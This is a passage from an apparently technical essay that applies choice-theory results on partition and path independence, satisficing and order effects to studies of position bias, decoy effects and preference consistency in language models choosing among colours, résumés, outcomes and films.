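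The theorem still holds for lists with repeated items, provided that partition independence holds for those lists too. This condition then rules out choosers that count. For example, a chooser might take the most frequent item, or the first of them if several are equally frequent. From (a, a, b, b, b, a, a, c, c, c) it takes a. If the list is cut in the middle, it takes b from the first half and c from the second, so the final choice is between b and c.

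### Order effects without cycles, and cycles without order effects

A chooser must have one strict ranking if it satisfies both partition independence and order invariance, but neither condition is enough alone. Partition independence still allows the order of the items to break ties, and order invariance still allows cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, as long as reordering the items doesn't change these choices. Adding order invariance to partition independence removes the ties, because in the theorem a tie is a pair in which reordering changes the choice.

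The table sorts the 46,656 possible rules for three items. That total is 2⁶ × 3⁶, because there are six lists of two items and six of three.

| What the chooser does | Order invariant | Partition independent | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a strict ranking | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Goes in a cycle on the pairs | Yes | No | 6 |
| Ranks the pairs, but takes a lower-ranked item from all three | Yes | No | 12 |
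| Follows a ranking with two items tied | No | Yes | 12 |
| Treats all three as tied | No | Yes | 2 |
| Anything else | No | No | 46,618 |

There are 2³ × 3 = 24 order-invariant rules, because each of the three pairs has two possible answers and the full menu has three.

Twenty rules are partition-independent. Six come from the rankings without ties. Another 12 come from the six rankings with one tied pair, either above or below the remaining item, because each of these rankings can have two labels. The last two come from the ranking with all three items tied, which can also have two labels.

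Algebraists also arrived at the figure of 20. If we treat choosing from a pair as an operation that turns two items into one, partition independence on three items means D(D(a, b), c) = D(a, D(b, c)), which is the associative law. In *Quasitrivial semigroups*, Couceiro, Devillet and Marichal (2017) study associative operations that always return one of their two inputs. Their key theorem shows that these operations have the same first-or-last form, and they note that it follows from older work on semigroups. They count 4 such operations on two items, 20 on three and 138 on four. With two items, every rule passes, so a test that shows only two options cannot detect a failure of partition independence. With four items, only 138 of roughly 3 × 10²⁹ rules pass.

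*List-rationalizable choice* (Yildiz, 2016) describes a chooser whose preferences can form a cycle but whose choices don't depend on the order in which options are presented. It first rearranges the options into a fixed order of its own. It then compares the first two, keeps the winner, and compares that with the next option until none remain. Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *a*, and the chooser's own order is *a*, *b*, *c*. It keeps *a* over *b*, then drops *a* for *c*. It takes *c* from all six orderings of the three items, so reordering them can't reveal the cycle. But if *a* is removed, it takes *b*, although it took *c* when all three were available.

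An observer can partly recover the private order from such choices. Since c loses to b, it can win the full menu only if a has already eliminated b, so c must come last. The observer can't tell whether a or b comes first. All six cyclic rules in the table work this way, one for each combination of a cycle and a last item. A program that sorted its options alphabetically before comparing them could also behave like this.

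For the 12 rules in the next row of the table, the choices from pairs form a ranking, and the rules depart from it only when all three items are present. They would pass a test that combined reordering with a check for cycles in pairs, but fail one that also compared the choice from the full menu with the choices from pairs.

Partition independence makes order invariance much easier to test. Order affects a partition-independent chooser only when items are tied, and any tie can be detected by presenting the two items in both orders. If the chooser picks the same item from both orders of every pair, it is order invariant on lists of any length. Without partition independence, passing this test on pairs doesn't guarantee order invariance on longer lists.

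### Satisficing

Satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1955, is the best-known way of choosing that depends on order and still satisfies partition independence. The chooser takes the first option that meets a given standard. In Rubinstein and Salant's version, the chooser takes the last option on the list if none meets the standard.

Suppose an employer hires the first candidate who scores at least 6. From four candidates with scores (4, 7, 9, 3), it hires the one with 7. If we split the list in the middle, the employer chooses 7 from (4, 7) and 9 from (9, 3), and then chooses 7 from (7, 9) because 7 comes first. Every other split also leads to 7. In the terms of the theorem, the satisfactory candidates form one tied group labelled "first", and the unsatisfactory ones form a lower group labelled "last".

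However, reordering the list changes the result. The employer hires 9 from (9, 7) but 7 from (7, 9). A tester who only split lists would miss that the employer regularly passes over its best candidate.

Another rule also stops early but fails the splitting test. It moves through the list while each item is better than the one before, and takes the last item before the first decline. From (7, 4, 9) it takes 7, because 4 is worse. If we delete the rejected 4, it takes 9. A rejected item can change this rule's choice by ending the search, whereas the satisficer compares each item with a fixed standard, so an item it rejects has no effect on the rest.

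Later work focuses on when a chooser stops looking. Dimitrov, Mukherjee and Muto (2013), in *List-based decision problems*, characterise a "stop-and-choose" rule that covers both satisficing and step-by-step comparison with a position bias. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2022), in *Decisions over Sequences*, extend the theory from finite lists to infinite sequences drawn from a finite set of options, and give testable conditions for satisficing on these sequences. They prove that if a chooser stops at some point on every possible sequence, then there is a fixed number of options beyond which it never looks, whatever the sequence. A tester can therefore refute such a rule with finitely many observations.

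### A knockout tournament

In a knockout tournament, the chooser pairs off neighbours on the list, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats this until one item is left. If a round has an odd number of items, the last one advances without a match. If the chooser's pairwise choices follow a strict ranking, the top item wins every match, so the tournament is order invariant and partition independent.

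Now suppose the pairwise choices form a cycle, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Given the list (a, b, c), the chooser first picks a over b, then c over a. If we split the list into (a) and (b, c), the chooser picks b from the second part, then a from (a, b). It chooses c from the whole list but a from the split list, so it fails partition independence.

It also fails order invariance, but tests on pairs would not reveal this because its answer to every pair is the same in both orders. With three items, the winner of the first comparison is always compared next with the one item that beats it, so the chooser takes the third item from every list. A tester who used only triples would therefore find that the choice depended only on position, even though the individual comparisons do not depend on order. The position effect comes from how the chooser combines them.

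### What a tie means

The theorem recovers a ranking with ties from behaviour, and a tie can be read as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a language model has to pick one item from a pair, it expresses indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B", whichever order the items are in. As evidence, they report that utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predict held-out choices better.

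Satisficing is a counterexample to the general inference. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, treat the order of a list as a "frame", information that affects the choice but not how good the options are. They point out that a satisficer may value one satisfactory option well above another. The employer in the example knows that a 9 is better than a 7, but its choices tie the two candidates because it stops looking once it finds either. A planner who cared about the employer's interests and controlled the order would put the better candidates first, but the recovered ranking doesn't show which of the satisfactory candidates are better.

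The better predictions that Mazeika and colleagues report don't show whether a model is indifferent or satisficing, because treating two options as tied can predict a satisficer's choices very well. Raising the standard in the prompt would help distinguish the two. If the prompt asked for a candidate who scores at least 8, for example, a satisficer's tie between candidates scoring 7 and 9 would disappear, but an indifferent chooser's tie should remain.

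A choice can also depend only on position. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives a pile of candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading any. An observer who sees only that the person took A over B may conclude that A is the better candidate. The person's choices are partition independent, with all the candidates tied and the label "first" breaking the tie. Reversing the pile would reveal the rule, because the person would then take B over A.

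According to the same chapter, if we treated the chooser as a robot that receives a description of a choice problem and returns an item, the finding that its behaviour is rationalisable would have no mental meaning. It would be a fact about procedure, namely that the robot's choices do not depend on how it goes about making them. Partition independence is also a fact about procedure, so it is useful even to someone who doubts that a model prefers anything.

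### When the tester does not record the order

Sometimes the tester knows which options were on the menu and which one the chooser took, but not the order in which the options appeared. The tester can summarise such data by collecting, for each menu, every option that the chooser takes in at least one order. For a partition-independent chooser, each menu's collection is the top tied group. These collections satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rational choice. The axiom requires that if options a and b are both on two menus, and the chooser sometimes takes a from the first and sometimes takes b from the second, then it must sometimes take a from the second as well. Rubinstein and Salant also prove that any collections satisfying the axiom could have come from a partition-independent chooser.

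It could also have come from a much less orderly chooser. For example, a chooser might pick the second item from every list of two or three. Every option on every menu is then chosen in some order, so the pooled data look like complete indifference and satisfy the axiom. But this chooser picks b from (a, b, c) and c from (b, c), which violates irrelevance of rejected options.

### Shuffled lists

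A tester can also count how often each option is chosen when the order is random. Suppose a random process draws one order for all the options, and each menu lists its own options in that order, so that removing an option leaves the others in the same relative positions. Here the chooser always gives the same answer to the same list, so all the variation comes from the random order.

Rubinstein and Salant call the resulting choice probabilities monotone if adding options to a menu never makes the chooser more likely to take one that was already there. They prove that a chooser is partition independent if and only if its probabilities are monotone for every distribution of orders.

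Partition independence is sufficient because deleting rejected options doesn't change the choice. Whenever the chooser picks x from the large menu in a given order, it also picks x from the small menu in the same order. So it is at least as likely to pick x from the small menu as from the large one.

The converse follows from distributions that put all the probability on a single order. With such a distribution, each option's chance of being chosen is 0 or 1. If the chooser takes x from a list, x has a chance of 1, and monotonicity keeps it at 1 when other options are removed. The chooser therefore satisfies irrelevance of rejected options, which is equivalent to partition independence.

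The words "every distribution" matter because a uniform shuffle can hide a failure. If all orders are equally likely, a chooser that always picks the second item takes each option half the time from a pair and a third of the time from a menu of three, so adding an option lowers each existing option's chance of being chosen, as it should. But if the order is fixed at a, b, c, the same chooser never takes b from (b, c) and always takes b from (a, b, c), so adding a raises the chance of choosing b.

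An even shuffle does detect the knockout tournament on a cycle. Item b never wins against a alone, but it wins a third of the time when c is added, because the last item in the order then wins and b is last in a third of the orders. A violation under any one distribution therefore proves that the chooser isn't partition independent, but passing under one distribution is only weak evidence that it is.

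The tester's choice of orders can also distort comparisons between options. Suppose a chooser treats a, b and c as tied and takes whichever comes first. The tester shows each menu in only two orders, a, b, c and its reverse, equally often. In every pair, each option wins half the time. From the full menu, a and c each win half the time and b never wins. A tester who saw only the full-menu results would rank b last, although the chooser treats all three alike. Rubinstein and Salant show that this mismatch is impossible under every distribution of orders if and only if the chooser is partition independent and no more than two items ever tie. With three or more options, testers therefore can't safely use one order and its reverse in place of every order.

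Limited attention is a plausible way for real choosers to break monotonicity. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal, with seven papers to consider and time to read only three. The papers had arbitrary numbers from 1 to 7. The share of students who would read each one was as follows:

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
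| Students who would read it | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

About two in five participants picked the first three of the seven papers to read, and almost one in five picked the first, the middle and the last. Suppose the fifth paper is the best. Few editors would read it, so few would publish it. Adding two worse papers to the end of the list would make the fifth paper the middle one, so editors who sample the middle would read it, and its chance of publication would rise. This assumes that people would sample nine papers the same way, which Rubinstein and Salant did not test.

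## Order effects in comparisons of résumés, colours and outcomes

When a language model changes its choice because two options swapped places, position has either broken a tie or overridden a preference. The model loses nothing when position breaks a tie, because both options are equally good by its own standard, but overriding a preference means that it sometimes chooses the option it otherwise favours less. Two studies from 2025 showed models each pair of options in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues attribute order effects to ties, while Yin and colleagues found small preferences behind many of them.

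### Order effects as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between them in pairs. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, then pooled the answers from both orders to estimate how often the model prefers one outcome to the other.

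To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that x wins against y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have equal means, each should win half the time. A constant answer of "A" also averages out to one half, so the procedure treats such a pair as a tie.

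Larger models more often chose the same outcome in both orders, but some order effects remained. On a random sample of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o leaned towards the letter "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

Mazeika and colleagues interpret habits such as always answering "A" as indifference, because averaging over both orders markedly improved predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models. Without averaging, always answering "A" looks like a firm preference for whichever outcome was labelled "A".

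This result shows that one half describes such pairs better than zero or one, but the true figure could differ slightly from one half. If a model slightly preferred one outcome but usually answered by letter anyway, averaging would improve the predictions in the same way. Ten answers in each order are also too few to reveal a slight preference. The standard error of the pooled share can reach 11 percentage points, so a split of 55 to 45 would be indistinguishable from a tie.

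Mazeika and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. With $3,000 on offer, it answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it took the car when the sum was $1,000 and the money when the sum was $10,000. They conclude that the model was indifferent between the car and $3,000.

A bonus for the letter "A" would explain all six answers equally well. Suppose the car is worth $3,500 to the model, and the letter "A" adds the equivalent of $1,000 to whichever option it labels. The model takes $3,000 over the car when the money is option A, although it values the car more. When the offer is $10,000 or $1,000, the difference in value exceeds the bonus, so the letter doesn't change the choice.

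Averaging over orders remains common. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, shows models every sampled pair in both orders. When an answer can't be read as a choice, the paper gives each outcome half a vote, so a refusal also counts as indifference.

Averaging over all trials can make a preference look weaker than it is on the pairs where content decides the choice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses older models' choices between texts. When Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions it had written with others, position decided 72% of the comparisons. The model chose its own description in 83% of the comparisons that content decided, but in only 63% of all trials.

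### First place for good options, last place for poor ones

Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose paint colours for a child's room and to choose between résumés for jobs as a mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist or real estate agent. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, and each model proposed its own colours.

The options came in four tiers of quality: Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh for colours, and Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak for résumés. Yin and colleagues checked that models chose items from each tier more often than items from the tier below. To find close contests within a tier, they kept pairs of colours in which neither won consistently, and sets of three in which each option won in at least one order.

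They then tried every order of every pair and triple at several temperatures, including 0 and 1. For colours, they asked about each pair 50 times in each order. For résumés, they also varied the candidates' names, which gave 768 comparisons of pairs and 960 of triples for each model and temperature.

The prompts asked for a colour or a candidate's name and didn't label the options with letters, so a habit of answering "A" can't explain the results.

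At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours. That position depended on the colours' tier. All three models favoured the first colour when comparing the best colours and the second when comparing the worst, but they switched at different points. The table gives their choices at temperature 1, in per cent.

| Model and tier | Pairs: first / second position | Triples: first / middle / last position | Pairs: one colour / the other, over both orders |
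|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Ideal | 98 / 2 | 81 / 16 / 3 | 53 / 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Fair | 89 / 11 | 55 / 31 / 14 | 56 / 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Plain | 31 / 69 | 3 / 83 / 14 | 55 / 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Harsh | 21 / 79 | 5 / 31 / 64 | 56 / 44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Ideal | 73 / 27 | 61 / 32 / 7 | 46 / 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Fair | 15 / 85 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 49 / 51 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Plain | 20 / 80 | 4 / 28 / 68 | 64 / 36 |
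| Claude 3 Haiku, Harsh | 15 / 85 | 14 / 69 / 17 | 61 / 39 |
| Llama 3 8B, Ideal | 72 / 28 | 60 / 16 / 24 | 47 / 53 |
| Llama 3 8B, Fair | 86 / 14 | 40 / 10 / 49 | 46 / 54 |
| Llama 3 8B, Plain | 60 / 40 | 21 / 24 / 55 | 52 / 48 |
| Llama 3 8B, Harsh | 16 / 84 | 5 / 15 / 80 | 35 / 65 |

The same shift occurred in the résumé comparisons and was often stronger. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate in all 192 Best-tier comparisons and the second in all 192 Weak-tier comparisons.

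Mazeika and colleagues instead observed that each model leaned towards the same letter on all the uncertain pairs in their sample. A model whose preferred position changes with the quality of the options must be responding to their content, even when position decides its answer. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest using the effect as a signal, since a strong preference for the first option may mean that both options are good.

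They also suggest, as a possible explanation, that a model compares each option with a reference point from its training data, then inflates the value of options above that point and penalises those below it. They add that it isn't clear how this would explain a preference for the middle option of three.

### Fragile preferences

Yin and colleagues divide preferences between two options into three classes, counting both orders equally often:

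- In a robust preference, the model takes the same option in both orders at temperature 0, and takes it more than half the time at temperature 1.
- In a fragile preference, position decides at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- In indifference, position decides at temperature 0, and each option wins exactly half the time at temperature 1.

In one example of a fragile preference, two options, a and b, have utilities of 5 and 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the chooser picks the first option in either order, as it would in a tie. It takes a from (a, b) because 5.2 is more than 5.1, and b from (b, a) because 5.3 is more than 5.

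To represent temperature 1, they add a random amount, drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, to the first option's utility. From (a, b), the chooser still takes a unless the random amount is below −0.1, so a wins with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. From (b, a), it takes b unless the amount is below −0.3, so b wins with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time. If the utilities were equal, the first option would win 75% of the time in either order, and each option would win half the time overall.

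To look for such preferences, they raised the number of answers for each pair of colours to 600. They report a significant preference in eight of the twelve cases (last column of the table), so the effect of position had hidden a preference at temperature 0 in most of the pairs.

The evidence is strong for three of these cases and weaker for the rest. The reported p-values for colours match one-sided tests, although nothing in the design predicted which colour would win. With two-sided tests, seven cases are significant, and only three remain so after correcting for twelve tests: Claude 3 Haiku's Plain and Harsh colours and Llama 3 8B's Harsh colours. The preferences are also small, which is unsurprising because Yin and colleagues picked pairs where position mattered. Five of the twelve résumé pairs showed a significant preference, and the largest was a 66 to 34 split.

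Whether a pair counts as a fragile preference or as indifference depends heavily on sample size. Two different options will rarely win exactly half the time each, so with enough answers almost any pair would count as a fragile preference. A slight lean might also come from the wording, because a model that has to write out the name of a colour may favour whichever name is the more probable text. The size of the preference is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

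Yin and colleagues find a larger distortion when they compare men with women. In the Good tier at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 67% of comparisons overall. It chose her 94% of the time when her résumé came second but only 41% when it came first, so reordering the candidates was enough to reverse the model's preference.

### What the list theorem allows

Neither study tests path independence, so this argument is an inference from their published figures. The results for pairs at temperature 0 can fit the ranking with ties in Rubinstein and Salant's theorem if good colours are labelled "first" and poor ones "last".

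Satisficing would produce the same pattern, and economic theory gives a reason to expect satisficing. In *Procedural Analysis*, Salant models a chooser as a simple machine and measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs to carry it out. The rule that best balances high utility against low complexity is a form of satisficing that favours early options in some cases and late ones in others.

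A simple satisficer sorts options into only two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever colour came first, both among Ideal colours and among Fair ones. A satisficer that did this would have to accept both tiers, so it would choose Ideal and Fair colours equally often across the two orders. But in the check on the tiers, the better colours won more often. Four tied groups, one for each tier, would fit this result better than a single standard, provided that the better colour wins in both orders.

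Triples are a harder test. Suppose a partition-independent chooser sees all six orders of three options equally often. The theorem then allows only five patterns of positions:

| Options tied for the top | Takes the first | Takes the middle | Takes the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two, labelled "first" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two, labelled "last" | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Three, labelled "first" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
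| Three, labelled "last" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single top option wins in any position, and it is in the middle in a third of the orders. If two options tie for the top with the label "first", the earlier one wins, so the middle option wins only when the lower-ranked option comes first, again in a third of the orders. If all three tie, the middle option never wins. The middle option therefore wins at most a third of the time, even if the chooser switches at random between partition-independent rules.

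GPT-4o-mini exceeded this limit at temperature 0 with the three whites, its Plain colours. It always chose the middle colour of three and almost always the second of two, so removing the rejected first colour from the list changed its choice.

Yin and colleagues call this preference for the middle a centrality bias, and it appeared in more than one set of colours. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle of three Harsh colours 83% of the time at temperature 0. For résumés at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle candidate in 86%, 92% and 82% of comparisons in the Good, Mediocre and Weak tiers. At temperature 0, Llama 3 8B instead chose the first of three Fair colours half the time and the last half the time, which doesn't match any row of the table.

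An order effect that violates partition independence is not necessarily harmful. A chooser that is indifferent between three shades of white loses nothing by picking whichever is listed in the middle, even though its choices fail the test.

### Separating ties from distortions

Slightly improving one of the options can distinguish a tie from a distortion. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues tried only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, which are too far apart to show whether the order of the options determines the choice at a single amount or over a wide range.

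The tester would also need to compare $3,100 with $3,000. The possible results are as follows, for a chooser that favours first place:

| Chooser | $3,100 against $3,000 | $3,100 against the car |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the car and exactly $3,000 | $3,100 in both orders | $3,100 in both orders |
| Satisficer that accepts all three | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first |
| Lets position decide between the car and a range of amounts | $3,100 in both orders | Whichever comes first |

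The pattern in the last row is plausible for language models, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that position never determined the choice when one option was plainly better. The pattern would also violate partition independence, because the car would tie with both $3,000 and $3,100 even though $3,100 is preferred to $3,000.

Such a chooser could lose money. Given $3,000, the car and $3,100 in that order, it could take the car over $3,100, then $3,000 over the car, and end up with $100 less than it could have had.

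Repeated answers at temperature 1 would show whether the model chooses the car or the money more often within the range where position determines its answer. If it favoured one, that would suggest a hidden preference. If it favoured neither, it might have no settled way to compare cars with money, which is different from rating them equally good.

Another test would offer "equal preference" as an answer on the pairs where position decides the choice. If answering "A" in both orders means indifference, the model should choose "equal" on those pairs and not on others. When researchers in *Mind the Gap* asked for stated preferences and allowed neutral answers, models gave neutral answers, including "depends", 48% to 100% of the time. Models clearly use such answers when offered them, but only a pair-by-pair comparison would show whether they do so where they would otherwise always answer "A".

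For triples, a tester would need both orders of all three pairs and all six orders of the full set. Lists that mix tiers would also help, because they can show whether position does more than break ties. A model that takes a Fair colour over an Ideal one because the Fair one comes first is choosing an option that it ranks lower in other comparisons.

### Results from newer models

The main models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Yin and colleagues also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model from 2025, on pairs of colours. At temperature 1, it chose the first colour 91% of the time in the Ideal tier, and the second 84%, 96% and 98% of the time in the Fair, Plain and Harsh tiers. This is compatible with the finding that larger models show fewer order effects overall, because a larger model may rate fewer pairs as nearly equal but still choose by position within those pairs.

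*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports results from July 2026 for nine models on 18 dilemmas, such as fairness against loyalty. It counts the dilemmas on which a model's most common answer was the same letter in both orders:

| Model | Dilemmas with the same letter in both orders, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 |
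| Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

A model that chose at random would score about 6, because with 20 answers per order the same letter often comes out ahead in both orders by chance. DeepSeek and Opus scored clearly above that, but Sonnet did not. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the small Claude Haiku scored much lower than Opus.

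The results also varied with how researchers accessed the models and whether reasoning was on. Opus's count fell from 11 dilemmas to 7 when they used Anthropic's API instead of its subscription software, and to 4 when they also turned on reasoning. DeepSeek's count fell from 18 to 4 when they turned on reasoning and changed the connection. On average, it then took its favoured side of a dilemma in about 82% of answers, up from 53%.

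These changes suggest that always choosing the same letter does not necessarily show settled indifference, because the same model took clear sides under other conditions. Reasoning might also have created new preferences, and the work does not treat the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, gave the same letter in both orders on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English, even at settings where it did no visible reasoning. In a separate run in Korean, with reasoning explicitly switched on, it did so on three dilemmas.

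However, reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing between investments. The estimated bias grew in size for all four and also changed direction for one.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions, moved the correct answer between four positions and compared the scores. It found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced position bias in almost every model, and that larger models were less biased. Since only one option is correct, a model that gets a question right when the answer is in one position and wrong when it is in another is not choosing between equally good answers, though it may be guessing.

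The clearest case of a tie is a choice between two identical options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered twelve models the same investment as both A and B. Nine of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. This supports the first half of the indifference hypothesis, that models with no reason to prefer either option settle on a fixed answer. The second half, that a fixed answer implies indifference, doesn't follow, because a bonus for one position would also decide every choice between identical options.

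## Adding and removing options in recommendation and hiring tests

Reordering a list leaves the menu unchanged, so a chooser can pass every reordering test and still violate path independence. To find the remaining violations, a tester has to add or remove options. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, did this with four small open models acting as film recommenders: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The scenarios came from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings, and tested four conditions from choice theory. Two of them are transitivity and Sen's α, which is the substitutes condition. The standard forms of the other two are:

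- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): an option that loses to another in a pair does not win when a third option joins them.
- Sen's β: a chooser that takes two options from a small menu takes both or neither from any larger menu containing the small one.

Every model violated every condition. The table gives the range of violation rates and shows which conditions follow from path independence.

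| Condition | Violation rate | Follows if the chooser takes exactly one option | Follows if it may take several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% | Yes | For strict preference, but not for ties |
| IIA | 30–59% | Yes | Yes |
| Sen's α | 37–65% | Yes | Yes |
| Sen's β | 4–6% | Yes, trivially | No |

A chooser that takes only one option can't violate β, because it never takes two options from the same menu. A chooser that makes shortlists can violate β and still be path independent. For example, suppose it prefers a to c but is indifferent between b and either of them. It shortlists both b and c when they are the only options, but when a is added, it keeps b and drops c. If shortlists are never empty, satisfying both α and β is equivalent to always shortlisting the options ranked highest on the menu, including ties, according to a single ranking.

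β is too strict a test for bundles. A recommender that ranks three films a, b, c and always returns the top two available will choose both b and c from {b, c}, but drop c when a becomes available. It violates β even though it follows a single ranking. Therefore only the violations of α and IIA, which were frequent, are evidence against path independence.

Upadhyay describes the gap between the low violation rates for transitivity and the high ones for α and IIA as a divide between pairwise choice and choice from sets. Part of such a gap arises because random choice violates these conditions at different rates. A chooser that answers at random produces a cycle on a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic. If it chooses from three films and then chooses again after one rejected film is removed, it switches half the time. If nine films remain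 instead of two, it switches eight times in nine. A 50% violation rate for α can therefore reflect pure chance when the menu starts with three films, but it would indicate considerable consistency when the menu starts with ten.

Position bias can also raise the rate. A recommender that always takes the first film passes the test for α if the tester deletes rejected films and keeps the rest in order. If the tester reshuffles the films before asking again, the same recommender switches as often as a random one. This problem may grow with the number of options, since *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early positions more strongly in longer lists, even when the answers were numbered in reverse.

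### The decoy candidate

An earlier hiring experiment balanced the order of the options. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. In the control condition, the model chose between two candidates, a target and a competitor. For a nursing job, the target had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the competitor had the reverse. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important.

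The treatment condition added a decoy with 2 and 5 years in the two qualifications. The decoy is worse than the target on both, but better than the competitor on patient care. Such a decoy can make people more likely to choose the target, which consumer researchers call the attraction effect.

Valkanova and Yordanov presented the three candidates in all six orders and averaged the results. They read GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly from the model, and for GPT-4 they collected 100 answers per order at temperature 1. The decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where a decoy with the same degree as the target did produce the effect. The average shift was larger with GPT-4. With 600 GPT-4 answers per condition, a shift from one half has to be about 7 percentage points to pass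 the 1% significance test they used for that model.

These rises are evidence against path independence for lists. Rubinstein and Salant proved that if a chooser is partition independent and the options are in random order, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Switching at random between partition-independent rules can't produce a rise either, if the chance of using each rule doesn't depend on the menu.

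This argument requires averaging over orders. In the nursing task, GPT-4 almost always chose the target when the options were listed as decoy, competitor, target, and almost never chose it when the decoy was removed. This comparison can't separate attraction from position, because adding the decoy at the front also moved the target from second place to third. Position alone can change a choice, since a chooser that always takes the second option would switch from the target to the competitor when the decoy was added.

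Position alone can't favour the target when results are averaged over all six orders. If a chooser avoids the decoy but otherwise goes only by position, swapping the target and the competitor in any list swaps which of them it hires, so each is hired half the time. If the target is hired more often than that, the cause must be something that distinguishes it from the competitor.

With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target more when the prompt used the same pronoun, "his" or "her", for both, even though pronouns have nothing to do with qualifications. A long warning that explained the decoy effect and recommended comparing candidates in pairs did not reliably reduce it in either model. Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV.

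### Compromise or the middle position

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found the attraction effect in several GPT models, along with three other effects known from human choice. One is the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when the other options on the menu make it the intermediate one.

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the software package PrefGraph, describes a test of GPT-4o-mini on five business tasks with five possible actions each. For each of 50 cases and five system prompts, the model chose from all ten pairs of actions and from five sets of three. At temperature 0, all 15 choices fit a single strict ranking 74% of the time for job applications and 92% of the time for technical alerts, with the other tasks in between. Random choices would fit a ranking only about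 once in 2,000 attempts.

Adding a third action nevertheless reversed the choice between the other two 37 times across the five tasks, most often with job applications. In one example, the model chose a phone screen over putting the application on hold, but chose to put it on hold once it could also reject the applicant. PrefGraph attributes this to the compromise effect. But if the prompt listed the actions in the order the documentation gives, the model chose the second action both times, so list position could also explain the reversal. GPT-4o-mini likewise chose the second option from lists of two and three shades of white, where no shade was an obvious compromise. Repeating the choice with the actions in every order would distinguish the two explanations.

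### Stronger models and reasoning

Models choose more consistently between pairs of options when they reason first. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms behind expected utility theory, in which a chooser ranks gambles by their average utility. Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out their thinking before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not.

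All these tests used questions with two options. To test completeness, Tak and colleagues asked each question in both orders and counted a changed answer as a violation, so this was partly a test of order invariance. To test transitivity, they compared the answers on three pairs. To test continuity, they checked whether the model switches only once between a sure sum and a gamble as the odds improve.

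The last axiom, independence, requires that a chooser who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. Despite the similar name, this differs from IIA because the third gamble is mixed into the two options and never offered as an option itself. Good results on these axioms therefore don't show whether a reasoning model keeps its choice when options are added.

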